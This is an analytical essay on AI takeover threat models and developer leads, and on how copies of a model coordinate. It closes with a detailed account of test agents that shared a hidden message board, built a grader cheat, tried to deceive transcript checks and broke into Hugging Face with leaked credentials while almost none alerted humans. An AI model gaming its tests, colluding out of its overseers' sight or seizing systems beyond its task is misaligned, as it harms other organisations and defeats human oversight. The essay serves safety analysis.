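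Most organisations are much slower than this. Alspach (2026) writes in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies still take weeks or months to install a patch after a flaw becomes public. According to the Times Leader editorial, 30 to 60 days is still normal at many organisations, even for critical flaws. The editorial also cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

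Attackers can be faster. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports figures from Google's threat intelligence group on a serious flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more had joined in within a week. Google's researchers suspect that AI helps attackers work out how to exploit a flaw from its patch or announcement. If so, publishing a patch can lead to attacks on organisations that are slow to install it.

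If four days were the attack time and 30 days the defence time, the leader would win even with no lag. But permanently disabling a rival AI developer would take many more steps than breaking into some companies through one flaw, and AI developers may repair their systems faster than an average company does. The numbers do show that making flaws easier to find doesn't shorten defence time by much if the repairs have to wait for people.

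According to the editorial, defenders have at least a temporary advantage, partly because attackers have used only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But that share could stay small even while attacks increased, because monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Attackers may also still exploit recently disclosed flaws.

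The editorial's stronger argument is that many of the flaws had existed for years, so finding and fixing them makes software safer. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders would be moving towards the point where more investment helps them. But disclosures were still rising in August, so there was no sign yet that defenders were running out of flaws to find.

The software that runs AI systems has the same problem. Google's group recorded more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers had exploited only a handful of them. Of the total, 212 were in programs that serve models to users, and some of these could let an attacker use up the owner's computing power or copy the model's weights. A follower could be close to the leader in general ability and still be running on programs like these.

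### Thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reason for thinking that a small lead could be decisive. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they compare two nuclear chain reactions that are nearly alike. Each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons in the first reaction and 1.02 in the second. If both start with a thousand neutrons, after 500 generations the first has practically none left and the second has about 20 million.

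Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to minds. Chimpanzee brains are in some ways very similar to human brains, but only humans built a technological civilisation. They don't claim that this happened suddenly, since early human societies diverged gradually from chimpanzee societies. Their best guess is that there is at least one similar boundary between today's AI and systems that can develop their own technologies. If so, the leading model could have crossed the boundary while a model slightly behind it on every test has not.

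This is their main reason for writing about a single AI. They point out that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT had almost no peers when they came out, even though others were working on similar systems. They admit that there may be no such boundary for machines and that companies might improve their models at a similar pace. A story about that would have needed several AI factions and their internal politics, which they thought would distract readers.

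The ChatGPT example supports only half of the argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT while its rivals were still building similar systems, but they then caught up, and ChatGPT did nothing to stop them. The first system to cross a threshold has a head start only until the follower crosses it too. That head start is decisive only if the leader can use it to finish an attack, or at least to get so far ahead that the follower's defence comes too late.

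How much a lead can do depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which the neutron comparison leaves out. A chain reaction gets through its generations in a tiny fraction of a second. Suppose an AI system gets 2% better with every round of improving itself. If a round takes a week because it requires new experiments, a one-month lead makes the system about 8% better. If a round takes an hour and the gains never shrink, the same lead makes it about 1.5 million times better. No real system could keep that up, because it would run out of chips or easy improvements, but a threshold argument still depends heavily on speed.

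### The case for continuous progress

The main objection is that AI hasn't progressed like this so far. Collier, in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier thinks it has already spent plenty of time between the two.

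The leader would also face stronger opposition if progress were continuous. In his essay on takeoff speeds, which Yudkowsky (2021) annotated, Christiano wrote that the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky found this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. But on Christiano's view, the first system able to attempt a takeover would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker ones. Some of them could be repairing software and watching networks, which would shorten the defence time.

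In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms replies that continuous progress needn't be slow. *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion. Harms also sees no reason why several systems couldn't take off roughly in parallel, and he quotes a passage from the book that imagines thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. In that scenario, no system needs a lead over the others, but they do need to act together.

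Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Combined scores have risen steadily, as Collier would expect, but individual abilities have sometimes jumped, as hacking did in April. So far, followers have had time to respond to these jumps.

Harms and Collier also disagree about whether gradual progress would give people more than one attempt. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Everything they learned from earlier spacecraft is useful, but if they miss, everyone dies. In the same way, people may learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt without gaining any experience of an AI that could succeed.

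In the comments, Clara Collier conceded that she was wrong to say the book required a full intelligence explosion, though she still thinks it needs a sharp break. She also doubts that any particular level of intelligence makes a system able to take over the world. Designing a virus, for example, might require many slow laboratory experiments however clever the designer is, and biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that an AI could skip them. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI is better than human experts but can't take over alone, and the result depends on how people and other AI systems respond.

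The inequality supports her last point. In the table above, a 60-day attack succeeds against a follower that is one month behind and needs 45 days to defend itself, but fails if the follower needs only 10 days. Harms's point about the asteroid still applies if the defenders are wrong about how much time they have, because they may not find out until the attack succeeds.

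## Could one developer still gain a large or secret lead?

Bostrom expected that a takeoff lasting years would leave several strong projects and no single winner. In 2019, Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued that even a takeoff this slow could put one project in a position to take over the world. He gave this a chance of at least 30%. A few months later, he realised that a central step of his argument was wrong.

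### Ideas and weeks

Kokotajlo guessed that, on a chess rating scale, Germany in 1939 would have scored about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, a gap that gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning. He concluded that a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to conquer the world at any time since the Industrial Revolution. Nobody gained such a lead, partly because technology leaked. England tried to keep its early industrial machines to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. He reasoned that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have then.

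Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian. Another weakness of the comparison is that his examples are countries, while a company would probably hold the lead in AI. A single company sent back to 1910 would have a much harder time conquering anything.

He used a toy model to show how a project could get so far ahead. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoarded ideas plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most ideas, and if ideas help it find more ideas, its lead keeps growing. It doesn't have to discover more ideas than the rest of the world combined, because it can also use the ideas that others publish.

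He mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a project is 100 ideas ahead and its follower finds 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If AI speeds up everyone's research and the follower now finds 1,000 ideas a year, a 100-idea lead lasts only about five weeks. Even if the leader extends its lead to 200 ideas in the meantime, it is only about ten weeks ahead.

Kokotajlo had assumed that a project could start the takeoff with a three-year lead and keep it. A three-year lead requires 300 hoarded ideas when 100 ideas appear each year, but 3,000 when 1,000 appear each year. He concluded that keeping the lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

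By the same arithmetic, the seven-week lead of 2026 would shrink to about five days if everyone's research sped up tenfold and the leader's advantage in ideas did not grow. The shorter lead could still be dangerous, because an attack might also take a tenth of the time. When a reader suggested that the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo said it might. His correction removes the reason to expect a slow takeoff to produce a large enough lead by itself, but a project that gained one some other way could still use it.

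He still thought this could happen if one company made a large share of all the progress. He expected 30% of the strategically relevant research to be enough if the company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. For example, if the world finds 1,000 relevant ideas a year, and one company hoards the 300 it finds while everyone else publishes the other 700, the company is 300 ideas ahead after a year. Followers gaining 700 ideas a year would need about 22 weeks to close that gap. After two years, the lead is about 45 weeks. With a 10% share, a year of hoarding gives a lead of only six weeks.

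These numbers hold only if nobody rediscovers the hoarded ideas or copies them from the company's products, and if no other company hoards ideas. If a rival finds and hoards 300 different ideas a year, which is closer to the situation in 2026, neither company gets ahead of the other, but both pull away from everyone else.

### Can a company afford to hoard?

Christiano objected that hoarding inventions costs a company money. A company that charges others for using its inventions can spend the income on finding more, while a hoarder falls behind in computing power. He added that if the hoarder's inventions made it much more productive than everyone else, it could grow as powerful as it liked by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a company that successful would attract attention, and a government would nationalise or tax it, or competitors would copy it. He also pointed out that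 DeepMind had lost money for years while its parent company covered the losses.

But he accepted that a rapid boom would make such patience harder to finance. An investor who can afford the leading project one year may be poor the next year compared with people whose companies sold their technology. Governments would not have this problem, because they could tax the boom to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he was much more sceptical about companies gaining such a lead.

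One reader suggested avoiding the dilemma by selling access to an invention without revealing how it works. The AI companies of 2026 do this, and they can also keep their best model in-house and sell a weaker one to pay for it. Customers can still distil, but only the models that the company sells.

### What outsiders knew, and when

Anthropic was open about Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, although most people couldn't use it. OpenAI was similarly open about GPT-6 Astra, warning in August that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version OpenAI released to customers refuses advanced hacking requests, so anyone who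 tests it will underestimate the full model's hacking ability.

The public learned about other models from their results. In October, OpenAI published proofs, produced with help from an unreleased model, for hundreds of mathematical problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. Outsiders could therefore check the work without access to the model.

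GPT-6.1 Astra became known when the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release. According to Exame, OpenAI said in a document of 18 November that it had delayed the model because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer can apparently keep a model from the public without knowing everything the model is doing.

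Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gave the fullest account on 24 November. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the two companies and said both had models far more powerful than any they had released. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how large the gap was. Employees worried about safety also have a reason to emphasise the gap. But neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputed that the gap was large.

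Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which customers could use the most advanced systems only through products for business, science and mathematics. This would partly answer Christiano's objection, since the company could keep earning money from a model that outsiders could not examine freely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The misaligned system in the Sable story does much of its early work before anyone outside its company has used it.

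Both companies have hidden models, so secrecy doesn't necessarily put either one far ahead. But the real gap between them could be much larger or smaller than the seven-week lead in the public rankings.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Nobody outside the companies has properly measured the gap between training a model and releasing it. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The first version had been on sale for about seven months, so the gap would be two to five months. If he meant the improved version released in October 2024, it would be six to nine months.

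Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could reach gold-medal standard in the most prestigious international mathematics competition, but the public would have to wait months for it. That model may not have been very useful for ordinary work. In the AI Frontiers version of the article, they warn that the gap between internal and public models could widen as AI speeds up research, since a company with sole access to a system that helps with research has a strong reason to keep it private.

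One person in an online discussion informally estimated that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, but did not know whether the estimate was any good. Epoch AI measured the four-month lag of open-weight models against closed models that had already been released. If the six-month estimate is right, open-weight models would be about ten months behind the best internal models, unless open-weight developers are also holding back better models.

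OpenAI has published some evidence of its own. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for a long time. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right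 token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76, so a small change in the score can go with a very large change in what a model can do.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's chart as showing a large leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. OpenAI's internal model was therefore still ahead of its released ones in November 2026, even though the company had just released a new model. The chart doesn't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Hindustan Times found no such figures from other developers, and comparing them would be difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The scores also don't measure what a model gains from later training, such as learning to reason through a problem at length.

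### Does automated research widen the lead?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the leading developer pulls ahead because its AI does the research. By 2026, AI was doing some of the research at the leading companies. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

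These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. OpenAI's models improved unusually fast in 2026, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki nevertheless thinks fundamental advances could start coming in rapid succession as soon as 2027, much as his company's models suddenly began solving one mathematical problem after another.

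Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is the models' capability and I is the rate at which new improvements arrive, acceleration sustains itself when

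ε(I, A) + ε(I, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. It tends to be low, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The product is AI's contribution. In an invented example, the first term is 0.4 and making algorithms 1% better raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability brings 0.8% more improvements, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows. If it brings 1.4% more, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

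Using data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if one extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. It has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

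Crossing that threshold would change how much a lead matters. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader seven weeks later, and neither gets more people or chips. Below the threshold, growth slows and the advantage of the leader's algorithms over the follower's shrinks. Above it, growth speeds up and that advantage increases, even though the leader is still only seven weeks ahead.

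The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps its developer now. A developer whose model is two points ahead of its rival's would do research about 19% more productively (1.09² ≈ 1.19), if the two were otherwise equal. With the eight-point gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and leading models, the advantage would be almost twofold (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99). An unreleased model gives its developer the full advantage, because the developer can use it for research long before customers see it.

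This extrapolates a long way from a rough estimate, and several bottlenecks could reduce the effect. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so an AI that proposes twice as many ideas will have to wait if the chips are busy. The developer may also run short of training data, or of people with the judgement to choose between experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient without getting much better at anything else. A developer could then have an enormous lead in AI research but only a small one in hacking or designing weapons.

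### Leaks and inspections

Kokotajlo expected leaking and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be doing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about human institutions generally. If technology advances ten times as fast while people think and meet at their usual speed, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Suppose a company loses all its secrets once a year. The most ideas it can have to itself is 100 if it finds 100 a year, and 1,000 if it finds 1,000 a year.

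A follower that steals a secret also doesn't benefit from it immediately. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. AI might help a follower understand stolen code much faster.

People at the AI companies talked to journalists in 2026, but they mostly revealed that stronger models existed. Knowing what is possible helps a rival, but much less than knowing how to do it. Such disclosures may do more to involve governments and the public, who can't restrain a project they have never heard of.

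Developers disclose some information deliberately. Pachocki shared his figures, accepting that they would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, because he wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could find out about a dangerous model well before its release. They would make it harder for a company to keep a lead secret, but they would not shorten the lead, since they would presumably have to keep the company's technical secrets.

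### Sabotage by rival states

A state that fears a rival's AI project may also try to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this to happen to any project that comes close to dominance. They are particularly concerned about fully automated research. A developer whose AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it, and even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. The country that did this might gain complete power over the others or lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so they would have reason to act before they knew which would happen.

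Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the damage might look accidental. If covert methods failed, the state could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

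They believe this standoff already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and insiders could still get at it. Small leads would be especially fragile. If sabotage ruined three months of the leader's work, a follower seven weeks behind would be about six weeks ahead.

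*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether sabotage would stay easy. Large projects, perhaps with state backing, will probably become much more secure. If they could resist hackers and other saboteurs, the arrangement would depend on the threat of missiles, and rivals would have to choose between accepting the leader's project and risking a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other doubters, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and RAND researchers who examined the risks of a preventive attack.

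The threat also depends on states knowing what their rivals have. A government that judged American AI by the public version of GPT-6 Astra would miss both the model's full hacking ability and whatever OpenAI had built since. It might find out only after a misaligned system had copied its weights to other computers, as Sable does, when destroying the original data centre would achieve little. A government could also overestimate a rival and attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to accept inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a facility's code and report only whether the facility was building a destabilising model.

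## Do many copies of one model act as one system or as many?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, many copies of Sable act as one conspirator. Real models also run as many separate copies, but each copy normally sees only its own task. If the copies can still work together, a developer could face a huge number of capable opponents even if no one has built a superintelligence. If they can't, ten thousand copies of a model are more like ten thousand separate workers, who would have to organise to take over.

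### Why there are so many copies

A developer trains a model once, producing a file of weights that any number of suitable machines can load. When a customer starts a session, a server runs the weights on that customer's text while other servers do the same for other people. Running another copy takes only more computing time, whereas a company that wants a second human expert has to find or train one.

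Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based the argument of his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on how many copies of an AI its developer could run. He set superintelligence aside and considered an AI that could do roughly anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that such a system might arrive around 2036, take about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train, and need about 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

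The copies would number more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number would grow. Karnofsky expected them to mostly behave, as people do before a revolution, until they had a real chance of winning. Because humans could shut down a few big data centres, the copies would first need some servers that were safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent the servers for them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing.

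The same calculation for a model nearer to those of 2026 gives a smaller number. Suppose that training takes 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, that each of these parameters costs two operations per token, and that a copy writes ten tokens a second, or roughly 450 words a minute. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

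copy-years = 5 × 10^26 / (2 × 10^11 × 10 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 8 million

If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could in principle run 32 million copies at once for three months. In practice, chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. At a fifth of the efficiency, they could run about 6 million copies.

The estimate of 8 million copy-years may also be too high because the assumed model may be too small. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 5 × 10^26 operations would let a model of this size learn from about 830 trillion tokens. Published training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens. A developer with that much computing power might use a lot of it for trial-and-error training or build a bigger model. With 500 billion active parameters, the estimate falls to 1.6 million copy-years. That is still far more than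 the number of people working at any AI company, though on some tasks a copy-year of a 2026 model is worth less than a year of an expert's work.

### Would numbers be enough?

Karnofsky openly assumed that the copies want to defeat humanity and will coordinate to do it, because he only wanted to establish that such an attack could succeed. Readers still doubted parts of his argument. They objected that a company that suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide who did what, and that many new products need physical trials that extra office workers can't speed up. The copies would also need power stations and spare parts after people were gone. One reader thought providing these would take many thousands of humanlike robots, perhaps a million. Another replied that the AIs could rely on existing chips and scrap for decades while they built what they lacked.

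A more serious objection is that before the copies rebel, they have to find one another, agree on a plan and know that the others are not informers. If they can email each other, an overseer can read the emails, or pretend to be a copy and ask about the plan. Anything that helps AI systems trust one another might therefore also make them easier to supervise. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective supervision for granted.

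Copies of one model have some advantages over human conspirators when coordinating. They share weights, so they start with the same knowledge and dispositions, and two copies in the same situation will often make the same choice. A copy can use what it would do itself as a first guess at whether another copy would join a plan, and it may not need to send a message.

Copies of one model are rarely in the same situation, though. One may be repairing payroll software while another translates a novel, and a developer may have told a third to report any misconduct by the other two. Their goals can also differ even when the same words describe them. If each copy's goal is for its own task to receive a pass, the copies have different goals, just as two chess players do when each is trying to win. A goal such as getting as many theorems proved as possible would be the same for every copy.

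A small amount of concern for other copies could overcome this. Suppose an agent (a copy that can use tools and act over many steps) has a 5% chance of passing its task. It could give up that chance to run an experiment that raises the chances of 700 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that cares only about its own result would not run the experiment. But the experiment should produce seven extra passes on average, so an agent that values another's pass at 1% of its own would run it. To that agent, the seven passes are worth 0.07 of its own pass, and it gives up only 0.05.

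*The AI in the Mirror* (Olivia Long and Carter Teplica, 2025) tested whether models cooperate more when they think they are playing against themselves. Four models played a repeated game in which players choose how many points to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its points. The researchers told the models they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. Telling them they were playing themselves sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. A game played for points is weak evidence about what agents would do in real computer systems, but the result does count against assuming that a model will automatically side with its copies.

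### The Hugging Face incident

Much richer evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when agents that were copies working together broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. It published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

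OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

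The agents could all fetch software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and found a way to leave them messages. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task and let them work out any flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI was not running it, so they could apparently have received full marks by just submitting the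 flags.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of jobs, and the agents that took them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Some agents hoped that the company's private data included records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. After another agent repeated this and posted instructions, hundreds stopped their other work to join in. In total, about 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and gained administrator-level access to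 several groups of machines less than 13 hours after taking control of the first server.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, not to steal answers. Many agents already believed that their task had no legitimate answer. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 were interested in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Interest in the grader was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two most common motives were often hard to separate.

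### One mind or an organisation?

The agents readily helped one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail. One agent with a very large budget left at first objected that it would lose its own chance if it ended its run early, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. The agents also understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

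But the agents often got in each other's way, as separate workers do. Agents overwrote shared files that others had asked them to leave alone. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message. The agent that first proposed rigging the end of a run to send back information about the grader later removed its own mechanism for doing this, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

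The group was therefore more like an organisation that had grown too quickly than like Yudkowsky's single mind that watches all its investments at once. This degree of unity is enough for Karnofsky's argument. Most of the agents also had compatible aims, because one good way of fooling the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The incident is much weaker evidence of how copies would behave if one could succeed only at another's expense.

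The cooperation did not come only from having the same weights. OpenAI found that some of its models had occasionally invented their own ways to pass messages during training, and that the training had then rewarded them for it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the research model's copies, so the agents did not need identical weights to cooperate, although cooperation between different companies' models is a harder case.

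The agents also overcame the problem of trust without keeping their plans secret. OpenAI could have read their messages at any time. Agents had built an earlier message board in the same store in May, and on 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test that was using such a board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The people who doubted Karnofsky were right that an overseer could read the messages, but this didn't help because the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand what was in them.

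Using more copies as overseers may not solve this. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

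### The agents that did not join

Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 attacked Hugging Face and about 500 did not. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board around the attack and had been there for at least four hours when it began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, so fewer than 55 of the roughly 500 had this much opportunity and stayed out. Most of the others probably missed the attack because they were there too briefly or at the wrong time, rather than refusing to join.

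Refusals were very rare. The investigators found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it completely. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none tried. A more typical agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

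Most of the agents never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 that did were at most about 6% of them. The rest were copies of the same few models in different circumstances, so staying off the board doesn't mean they had better values. Only 22% of the tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had let them reason for longer. The same weights can therefore produce thousands of agents that do their work and hundreds that attack another company, depending on their tasks and how long they can reason.

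### Why this was not a takeover attempt

The agents took control of computers that did not belong to them, hid some of their actions and ignored limits that they understood. Those would also be early steps in a takeover, but the agents were ultimately trying to pass a test. The agent that had handed out hundreds of jobs hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs in the test. When the agents it sent to check found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its own run also ended soon afterwards. Several agents gave their notes to others when their runs were about to end. Most of their deception was aimed at automatic graders and security checks, and they rarely discussed hiding from people. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while exploring what it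 could do.

This is only partly reassuring, because 66 of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators examined showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Power over other people's systems is useful for many purposes, even minor ones such as passing a test, so a group of agents can seek a good deal of it without wanting to rule anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

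The investigation's terms also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent inquiry. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

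### Shared flaws and shared repairs

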